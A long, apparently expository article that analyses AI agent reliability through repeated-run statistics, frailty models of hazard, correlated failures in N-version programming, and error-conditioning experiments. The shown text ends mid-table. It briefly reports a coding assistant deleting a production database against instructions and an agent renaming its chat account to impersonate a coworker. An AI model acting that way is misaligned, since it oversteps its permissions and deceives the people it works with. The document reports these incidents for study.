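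Raising a benchmark's average success rate to the power k also gives the wrong pass^k. Tran-Truong and Le (2026) show in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* that hidden differences between tasks or running conditions make the true pass^k higher than this estimate, and the true pass@k lower than the corresponding estimate. They propose using the size of the discrepancy to detect such differences. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends comparing pass@k with pass^k, since a wide gap suggests that success depends heavily on chance. In the GPT-5 example, the gap at six runs is 32 percentage points, almost exactly the share of tasks with mixed results.

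In an October 2026 preprint, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría applied pass^4 to METR's data to estimate the task length at which each model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all four runs. According to Zhao, the ordinary 50 percent horizon was on average 2.33 times as long as this four-run horizon on the original suite and 2.39 times as long on Time Horizon 1.1. At these ratios, an agent with an ordinary horizon of 16 hours would have a four-run horizon of just under 7 hours.

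If agents always succeeded or always failed on each task, the single-run and four-run horizons would be equal. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, each run would need an 84 percent chance of success for all four runs to succeed half the time. On a log-logistic curve with a slope between 0.84 and 1, that would make the four-run horizon 5 to 7 times shorter than the single-run horizon. The observed ratio lies between these cases, so success depends on both which task is chosen and chance within the task. Zhao uses the same repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, which requires stronger assumptions.

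### Consistency on other benchmarks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between runs for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

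Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Some variation remains, because rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers can change the output. Agents often need a higher temperature to perform best, so these tests may overstate how consistent the agents would be in practice.

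The researchers scored outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. With only five runs the score is biased upwards, and a set of pure coin-toss tasks would average 0.2 instead of 0. The mix of tasks in the GPT-5 example would score about 0.73.

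Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more from run to run. The formula may also be partly responsible, because it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so a weak model that fails almost every task scores close to 1.

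Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, consistency either rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels. One might instead expect consistency to be lowest at the middle level, since agents should nearly always pass easy tasks and fail hard ones. Three levels are a coarse division, though, and tasks that GAIA's designers put at the same level can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model.

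Low consistency on these benchmarks is compatible with the 83 percent unanimity in METR's data, because those data pair many AIs with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for them to produce mixed results.

### Separately written programs also fail together

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate programmers write versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that the cost of writing every program several times mostly confined the technique to safety-critical systems. People have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

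The case for the method assumed that versions fail independently. If so, two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new test cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that other researchers had tested on several million cases in an earlier experiment.

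The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the researchers' test statistic implies about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 cases, and another, written at the other university, failed on all of the same cases. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

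Different programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

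Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together without sharing any particular mistake. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we choose two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

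(average θ)² + variance of θ

This is the same formula as for two runs of an agent, with failures in place of successes and inputs in place of tasks. The programs fail independently overall only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time, instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

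Small differences in difficulty between inputs can matter a great deal when the required failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on 1 input in 5,000, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, a majority vote needs 17 programs to fail that rarely.

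### Retries, voting and parallel agents

Retrying helps only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. In the GPT-5 example, even unlimited attempts would solve at most two-thirds of the tasks. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent can't do. The first attempt succeeds 50 percent of the time. After one failure, the next attempt succeeds 17 percent of the time, after two failures 10 percent, and after three 6 percent. If each attempt costs the same, the third gives a fifth as much chance of success for the money as the first. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but removes the option of stopping early.

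These figures assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Without a way to check, a user with six results has to pick one, and a random pick is right 50 percent of the time, no better than a single run. With a reliable checker and up to six attempts, the agent solves 98 percent of the mixed tasks. The checker doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails, except by showing that they remain unsolved.

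An unreliable checker makes retries risky. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 10 percent of incorrect ones, with each decision independent. The agent keeps trying until the checker accepts a result or has rejected six.

| | One attempt | Up to six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 50% | 63% |
| Accepted but wrong | 5% | 19% |
| Nothing accepted | 45% | 18% |

The extra attempts add 13 percentage points of correct results and 14 of wrong ones that look correct. Most of the wrong ones come from tasks the agent can't do, where each further attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass the checker. Automated tests can be much worse than this hypothetical checker. METR found that human maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects.

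Retrying also works only if a failed attempt leaves no lasting damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A checker can detect such a failure afterwards, but the agent can't start again cleanly unless it was working on a copy of the system or has a backup to restore.

Voting can be used without a checker if the results can be compared. If an agent gives the correct answer 70 percent of the time and its wrong answers all agree, a majority vote among three runs is right 78 percent of the time. If it is correct only 30 percent of the time, the vote is right 22 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run. Eckhardt and Lee found the same reversal for inputs that most programmers handle incorrectly. In the GPT-5 example, voting does not change the average success rate, because the agent has an even chance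 of success on each mixed task. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ, because the correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

Using different agents may work better than rerunning the same one, provided they fail on different tasks. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, and showed that this can make joint failures less likely. The gain could be large for AI agents. For example, with a reliable checker and two agents that each have GPT-5's pattern of results, at least one agent succeeds 58 percent of the time if the same tasks are hard for both, which is no better than two runs of one agent. The figure rises to 75 percent if the tasks that are hard for one are unrelated to those that are hard for the other, and to 92 percent if each always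 solves the tasks that the other always fails.

*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for coding agents, describes how to measure the gain from giving the second attempt to a different agent. Two agents each attempt every task three times. For each task, multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that both fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. Averaging this chance over all tasks and comparing it with each agent's own pass@2 shows whether the second attempt should go to a different agent. The comparison is needed even when the agents come from different developers, because they may still fail on the same tasks, just as programs written at separate universities failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

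## Does the failure rate fall within a task, or do tasks differ in difficulty?

Suppose an agent faces an equal mix of two kinds of task at every length. Its hazard is always 0.1 per human hour on the easy kind and always 2 per human hour on the hard kind. These are rates, like λ in S(t) = e^(−λt), so they can exceed 1. The agent gets through one hour of an easy task 90 percent of the time and one hour of a hard task 14 percent of the time. Its average success rate is

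S(t) = ½ e^(−0.1t) + ½ e^(−2t)

The last column of the table shows the pooled hazard, which is the hazard calculated from this average curve.

| Human time | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% | 13% | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% | 2% | 0.14 |
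| 4 hours | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 0.05% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard drops by a factor of ten, even though each task's hazard stays constant. Beyond an hour or two, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the pooled hazard approaches theirs. A Weibull curve through the 1-hour and 4-hour success rates has a shape κ of 0.37, the same value Hamilton found for people in METR's data.

The cause of the fall matters for deciding how to organise the work, though not for predicting success on a new task from the same mix. If the hazard within each task really falls, a fresh run that takes over halfway returns to the high initial rate. If it rises, dividing the work among fresh runs should reduce failures. In the mixture above, a handover makes no difference.

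### An old problem in demography

In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) studied this effect in human death rates. They developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty, and concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, and the group's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's.

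*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples from other fields. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time since release, and it can fall this way even if none of them is gradually reforming. Suppose 80 percent have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the other 20 percent a constant hazard of 0.01. The overall rate starts at 0.05 and approaches 0.01 as the higher-risk prisoners reoffend and are no longer counted.

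Their engineering example is the "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate of a batch of devices starts high, falls, and later rises as the devices wear out. The early fall may come from a few defective devices with a high constant failure rate, while the others wear out steadily from the start. An engineer who stopped observing early would see the batch's failure rate fall even though no device was becoming more reliable.

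For agents, frailty is an unobserved multiplier on a task's hazard. It represents how hard the task is for the agent beyond what its length suggests. Ord raised the possibility that tasks differ in this way in the 2025 footnote on pooling. Ord later concluded from Hamilton's fits that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which is a claim about the hazard within a single task, but the fits describe only the hazard pooled across tasks.

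Nguyen and Fithian found that METR tasks that take humans equally long vary in how hard they are for AI, as this explanation requires. Their finding leaves open how much of the falling pooled hazard this variation explains.

### What a success curve implies about a single task

Zhao shows that it could explain all of it. Any log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less can come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. The result follows from classical theorems, and for β = 1 it takes one line to check. Suppose the hazards of different tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

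∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is METR's curve with β = 1.

With a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the median task in this mixture has a half-life of 16 hours. One task in ten has a half-life below 4.8 hours, and one in ten above 105 hours. The pooled hazard falls exactly as it would for an agent whose hazard declined in the same way on every task. Slopes below 1 require hazards that vary even more between tasks. A mixture of constant hazards can't produce a slope above 1, because the log-logistic hazard then rises at first and the mixture's pooled hazard never rises.

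Zhao then considers tasks whose hazards can change over time. In this frailty model, every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, multiplied by the task's own frailty. A mix of such tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β, and a Weibull curve with fitted shape κ if and only if k is at least κ.

The bound works in one direction because mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make the success rate decline more gradually. As length increases, easy tasks make up a larger share of the successes, which lowers the pooled hazard. The hazard within each task may fall more slowly than the pooled hazard, stay constant or rise, but it can't fall faster. A κ of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading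 AI models.

More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured log-logistic or Weibull success curve can't rule out a hazard that rises within every task. Zhao says that an October 2026 preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, *Three hazards under one horizon*, makes a similar argument informally. It treats the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts of agent failure as descriptions of different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommends that benchmarks publish the distribution of success rates across tasks, measured from repeated attempts, and include versions of realistic tasks at controlled lengths.

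### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task share its frailty, so we can use how often their outcomes agree to estimate how much tasks differ. We can then work out how much of the decline in success with task length must come from within tasks.

Let H(t) be the cumulative hazard that a task of average frailty builds up over length t. A task with frailty Z then has a success probability of e^(−Z × H(t)). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, e^(−2Z × H(t)), which is what one run would have if the cumulative hazard were twice as large. If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard doubles when the length doubles. With a within-task shape k, H(t) is proportional to t^k, so it doubles when the length increases by a factor of 2^(1/k). Averaged over tasks,

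probability that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

On a chart where each doubling of human time takes up the same horizontal distance, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/k doublings. The hazard is constant if the shift is exactly one doubling, falling if the shift is larger, and rising if it is smaller.

Here are three agents with the same single-run curve, a log-logistic with a slope of 0.8 and a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

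| Within-task shape k | Hazard inside each task | One run succeeds at 16 hours | Two runs both succeed at 16 hours | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 50% | 33% | 6.7 hours |
| 1 | constant | 50% | 36% | 8 hours |
| 2 | rises | 50% | 43% | 11.3 hours |

Closer agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it means that frailty varies a great deal between tasks. That variation alone would make average success decline very gradually with length, so if success declines faster, the decline on each individual task must be steep.

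In the earlier GPT-5 example, one run succeeds half the time and two runs both succeed 5 times in 12, which implies a k of about 1.7 if the slope is 0.84. Merlet Echavarría's comparison of single-run and four-run horizons gives a similar value. In the frailty model, the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/k), so the observed average ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a k of about 1.6.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

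- Runs are independent once the task is known. If runs launched together share a fault, they agree more than they should and the hazard appears to rise.
- Frailty multiplies a task's hazard by the same factor throughout, so every task has the same hazard shape. Zhao's main estimates take this shape to be a Weibull.
- Frailty has the same distribution at every task length. If longer tasks are harder per human hour, the estimate of k is too high.
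- The average success curve is log-logistic.
- The kind of task doesn't change with length in a way that distorts the shift. Nor does the chance that a task was rerun or a run discarded depend on length and difficulty jointly.
- The human times are accurate. Random error in measuring them usually makes k look too low.
- The first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps done as a short task. This is the prefix assumption, and without it k doesn't describe the inside of a task at all.

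The Weibull assumption matters least. Zhao shows that if the average hazard within a task never increases as the work proceeds, the two-run curve lies at least one doubling from the single-run curve, whatever the hazard's exact shape. So if the other assumptions hold, a shift of clearly less than one doubling is evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of runs, keeping only AI models with two or more runs on at least 60 tasks. This left 33 models in the Time Horizon 1.0 data and 20 in the 1.1 data. The frontier group is the models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fits, 5 in the older data and 10 in the newer. The two suites share 155 tasks, so the second set is not an independent replication of the first.

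No interval contained only values that indicate a falling hazard. Zhao varied the choice and weighting of tasks, producing 374 usable estimates from the older data and 252 from the newer, and also tried comparing only runs launched at different times. Because the estimates reuse the same runs, having many of them adds little evidence. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard doesn't fall.

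Many of the intervals for frontier models lie entirely in the range where the failure rate rises. The table gives estimates from cross-batch pairs, which are pairs of runs from batches started at least an hour apart. Using these pairs avoids agreement caused by a temporary fault in one batch. The table shows k, converted from the 1/k that Zhao reports, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | k, Time Horizon 1.0 | k, Time Horizon 1.1 |
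|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3–5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3–5.8) | 2.2 (1.1–4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9–8.1) | 2.2 (1.2–4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3–6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6–33) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 1.5 (0.84–2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04–3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95–3.6) |

All five intervals from the older data are above 1, as are three of the five from the newer data. The other five frontier models in the newer data had too few cross-batch pairs. If k is 2.2, the hazard more than doubles each time the agent gets twice as far through the task, and the second half of the task accounts for 78 percent of the cumulative hazard.

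The result does not depend on METR's shortest tasks. With all pairs of runs included, the intervals are above 1 for all five frontier models in the older data and nine of the ten in the newer data. Removing the single-step tasks changes neither count.

The source of the human times matters much more. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed, the count fell to three of five in the older data and none of ten in the newer. This restriction widens the intervals because it discards most of the longest tasks in the 1.1 suite, but the estimates also move towards a constant hazard. Across all eligible models in the 1.1 data, the median k is about 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with only timed tasks and 1.0 with only estimated tasks, although the last figure covers fewer models.

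Both subsets give a lower k than the full set, which is odd. This could happen if the tasks with estimated times are mostly the longer ones and are also unusually hard for their stated length. Combining them with shorter, timed tasks would then make success fall faster with length than it does within either group, and the method would attribute the extra fall to how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or the changing mix of tasks could explain the result, but has not established either.

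Correlated runs are less of a concern in the newer data. Runs of the same task would need a leftover correlation of at least 0.26 to bring a frontier model's k down to 1, and Zhao's estimate of the extra correlation within batches for these models has an upper limit of 0.07. In the older data, that upper limit is 0.82, above the 0.57 that could overturn a result, so the conclusion for those five models depends on the cross-batch pairs. These pairs do not remove correlation whose cause persists from one batch to the next.

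The older data suggest a rising hazard for o3 and GPT-5, even without repeated runs. Their fitted slopes are 1.07 and 1.11, and the frailty model requires k to be at least as large as the slope. This argument assumes that the true success curve is log-logistic. A log-logistic curve fitted to tasks with one constant hazard would also have a slope above 1, so the slopes alone don't show whether the hazard rises.

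Zhao also describes *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. Its independent analysis of METR's data estimates the distribution of frailty from the repeated runs, without imposing a formula, and also finds within-task shapes above 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on Zhao's particular estimator, but both analyses use the same data and assume that difficulty doesn't change with task length. According to the paper, data of this kind can't be used to check that assumption.

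### The prefix assumption

We can read k as describing what happens within a task only if the first hour of a 2-hour task is as hard as the same hour of work done as a separate task. This assumption could easily be false, because a longer task may come with more instructions and files that the agent has to deal with from the first step.

An agent might complete a 1-hour task 80 percent of the time and a 2-hour task that begins with the same work 40 percent of the time. If the prefix assumption holds, it gets through the first hour of the 2-hour task 80 percent of the time. It then completes the second hour in half of those runs, so its risk of failure rises from 20 percent in the first hour to 50 percent in the second.

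Now suppose the extra material in the long task makes the first hour harder, so the agent gets through it only 60 percent of the time. To finish 40 percent of long tasks, it must get through the second hour 67 percent of the time. The risk of failure then falls from 40 percent in the first hour to 33 percent in the second. Someone who knows only the success rates of 80 and 40 percent can't tell this case from the previous one, and would wrongly conclude that the risk rises here.

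Zhao proves a general version of this. If a task's success rate never increases as the task gets longer, we can always draw a single survival curve through the success rates at the different lengths. That curve describes an imaginary agent that satisfies the prefix assumption and has the same success rate as the real agent at each of those lengths. Repeating the runs doesn't help us distinguish the two agents, because we only see whether the whole task succeeded in each run, and any statistic calculated from these outcomes has the same distribution for both.

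End-of-task results can sometimes contradict the assumption. The simplest case is when an agent succeeds more often on a longer version of a task than on the shorter version it contains. Repeated runs of each task can reveal subtler contradictions. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the shorter versions and always fails on the rest, but has an even chance of succeeding on every longer version. The average success rate is 50 percent at both lengths, but the agent sometimes completes longer versions of tasks whose shorter versions it always fails. The most likely violation in practice seems to be that longer tasks are harder from the start. This usually produces no contradiction, because it only makes success fall faster with length.

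Zhao and the anonymous authors both work through a simple case of this effect. Suppose the hazard within a task has shape k, and the hazard throughout the task also scales with the task's total length raised to the power η. The end-of-task results then look like those from a within-task hazard of shape k + η. An apparent shape of 2.2 could therefore come from a rising hazard with k = 2.2 and η = 0, a constant hazard with k = 1 and η = 1.2, or a falling hazard with k = 0.7 and η = 1.5.

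The size of η for METR's tasks is unknown, and it may vary with task length. In Zhao's experiments on a list-based arithmetic task, models did worse on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task, which corresponds to a positive η. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which suggests the opposite, since the longer tasks over that range are easier per human minute.

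Testing the assumption requires pairs of tasks that start with the same work but differ in length, and a record of whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. METR's suite has no such pairs.

### Where failed runs go wrong

The best remaining evidence that the failure rate falls within a task comes from the logs of failed runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Zhao) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, each paired with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people checked every failed run and decided the final labels.

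In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the error that eventually caused the failure by step 7. The median failed run became unrecoverable at about step 12, judging by what followed, and showed the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Most of the decisive errors were epistemic, meaning mistakes in what the agent knew or believed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run and was most often a wrong decision or an invented fact. Claude located and classified these faults without human review. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those Claude placed the original fault earlier than the marked mistake.

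Both studies are consistent with a plausible explanation for a falling hazard. At the start of a task, an agent has to interpret the instructions, find the relevant information and choose an approach. If it does these correctly, much of the remaining work may be routine. Both studies also use evidence from within the runs, unlike the calculations based on success rates.

But early errors are common in failed runs even under a constant hazard, because a run that fails early can't fail again later. Zhao and colleagues studied runs that averaged about 35 steps, including the successful ones, and 34 percent of all runs succeeded. If every run were 35 steps long and had the same constant hazard per step, half of the failures would occur by step 13. That is later than the median decisive error, at step 7, but close to the point where the median run could no longer be saved.

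The gap between steps 7 and 13 could reflect a falling hazard or the mixture effect again. The 89 tasks in the study differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones would produce many early failures even if the hazard on each task were constant. Each task has up to 21 runs, so runs of the same task could be compared, but each comes from a different combination of model and agent program.

Expressing an error's position as a share of the run creates another problem, because agents often continue long after going wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The mistake counts as early mostly because the run went on for so long afterwards. Steps are also a different measure from human time, and neither study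 measured how much human work the first seven steps represent.

The logs therefore make a falling failure rate within a task plausible but don't establish it, and METR's repeated runs don't rule it out. An agent could be most likely to go wrong at the start of every task and still show the agreement between runs that Zhao measured, if longer tasks are sufficiently harder from the first step.

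## Does each step fail independently of the steps before it?

METR records one result per run, so its data can't show directly whether an agent becomes more error-prone as it works. Researchers who score every step can observe this, and most of them use artificial tasks, such as keeping a running total, because they can calculate the correct answer at each step.

### Step accuracy and task length

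In the chain of steps behind Ord's half-life, an agent with accuracy p per step completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest chain the agent can complete at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Longest chain at 50% success | Longest chain at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
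| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than a point to a single-step score, but it makes the longest chain a model can complete at a given success rate about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, and step accuracy was not constant in their own experiments.

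### Adding repair

Suppose the agent catches and fixes each error with probability c before it does any damage. The rate of errors that remain is (1 − p)(1 − c), so the chance of completing n steps becomes

S(n) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps and never fixes any completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If it fixes 80 percent of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2 percent. It then completes the task 82 percent of the time, and the task length it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 346.

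The steps in this model are still independent, because a repaired error has no effect on later steps. In practice, a failed command and its error message usually stay in the context, the text that the agent reads before choosing its next action. They could make later errors more likely or help the agent avoid them. The table shows how much this might matter for an agent that starts with a 1 percent error rate and fixes 80 percent of its errors.

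| Effect of the first repaired error | Success over 100 steps | Success over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 82% | 45% |
| Error rate doubles to 2% | 77% | 26% |
| Chance of repair rises to 90% | 84% | 60% |

The changes are modest over 100 steps and large over 400. In the second row, the hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent per step during the run, while in the third it falls.

Whether one error makes another more or less likely affects the success rate only when an agent can recover from errors. If agents could never repair them, the first error would ruin the task regardless of what followed.

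### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

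Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each update against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make every later turn wrong, and the drop meant that the models were making new mistakes more often.

A model's accuracy could fall over successive turns because the conversation is getting longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning.

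Larger models were much less sensitive to length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all answering without reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they still got worse as the researchers added errors to the history.

By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern in the text. Another possible explanation is that their input didn't include their reasoning from earlier turns, and what they wrote at turn 100 didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, the result applies less to real work, where an agent often has to use its earlier results.

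*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning models, like other models, were less accurate when more of their previous answers were wrong. This held for most of the tasks tested, though models were more robust on code. The finding doesn't refute the earlier result, because the researchers observed mistakes instead of inserting them. Early and late errors can both come from a difficult problem, even if the early ones don't cause the late ones.

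*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. (This is a different team from the one that studied failures in multi-agent systems.) Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1 percent of the time when it made no invalid actions, and 6.7 percent of the time when invalid actions and their error messages took up at least 40 percent of the text.

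The researchers then paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three invalid actions with error messages, without changing the simulated household or the number of remaining actions. These insertions lowered success by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, but neutral text of the same length also lowered it, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The errors lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did.

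That is evidence against independent steps, but the effect is much smaller than the 33-point gap in the unmodified runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the worst runs may have contained far more than the three inserted errors. Still, much of the gap probably exists because hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures. Wang and colleagues found gaps of 17 to 66 points for 15 combinations of model and environment, including some with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they ran the insertion experiment only with Qwen3-8B.

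### The record of an error and its consequences

An invalid action in ALFWorld changes only the text. Many errors also change the world, for example by putting a wrong value in a database. Removing the record of such an error cleans the context but leaves the wrong value in the database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied this with planning tasks in which agents use tools to find values and enter them in a grid. They saved 319 runs at a point where an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each one. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

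Recovery was 66 percent with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, against 51 percent with an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value lowered recovery from 50 to 44 percent. Both the informative note and the rewritten history showed the correct value, but the rewritten history implied that nothing was left to fix.

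So a record of a past error is useful to later steps if the error still needs fixing, but a record of failed actions that changed nothing is mostly a distraction. A single number for how much each mistake raises the later error rate would not capture this difference.

### The same steps in a longer task

Steps can depend on their surroundings in ways that don't involve mistakes. Zhao tested whether a step becomes harder simply because it is part of a longer task, which would violate the prefix assumption.

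In Zhao's task, a model starts with a number and repeatedly calculates

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

taking each a_k and b_k from two lists in the prompt. Every x stays between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic doesn't get harder. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao preregistered four experiments, each with 100 new sequences, and ran every sequence eight times at each length.

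In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B with reasoning got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72 percent) when it had 48, although the calculations in those 24 steps were identical. In later experiments with the same model, accuracy fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. When Zhao doubled the task from 48 to 96 steps for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 points. Some of that model's long runs gave no readable answer, but the drop would still be at least 22.8 points if all of those had been correct.

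The longer task has longer lists and more values for the model to calculate. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This required an extra instruction, so Zhao also measured the effect of adding that instruction to the short task. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced accuracy.

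| Change | Qwen3-8B, 24 to 48 steps | gpt-oss-20b, 48 to 96 steps |
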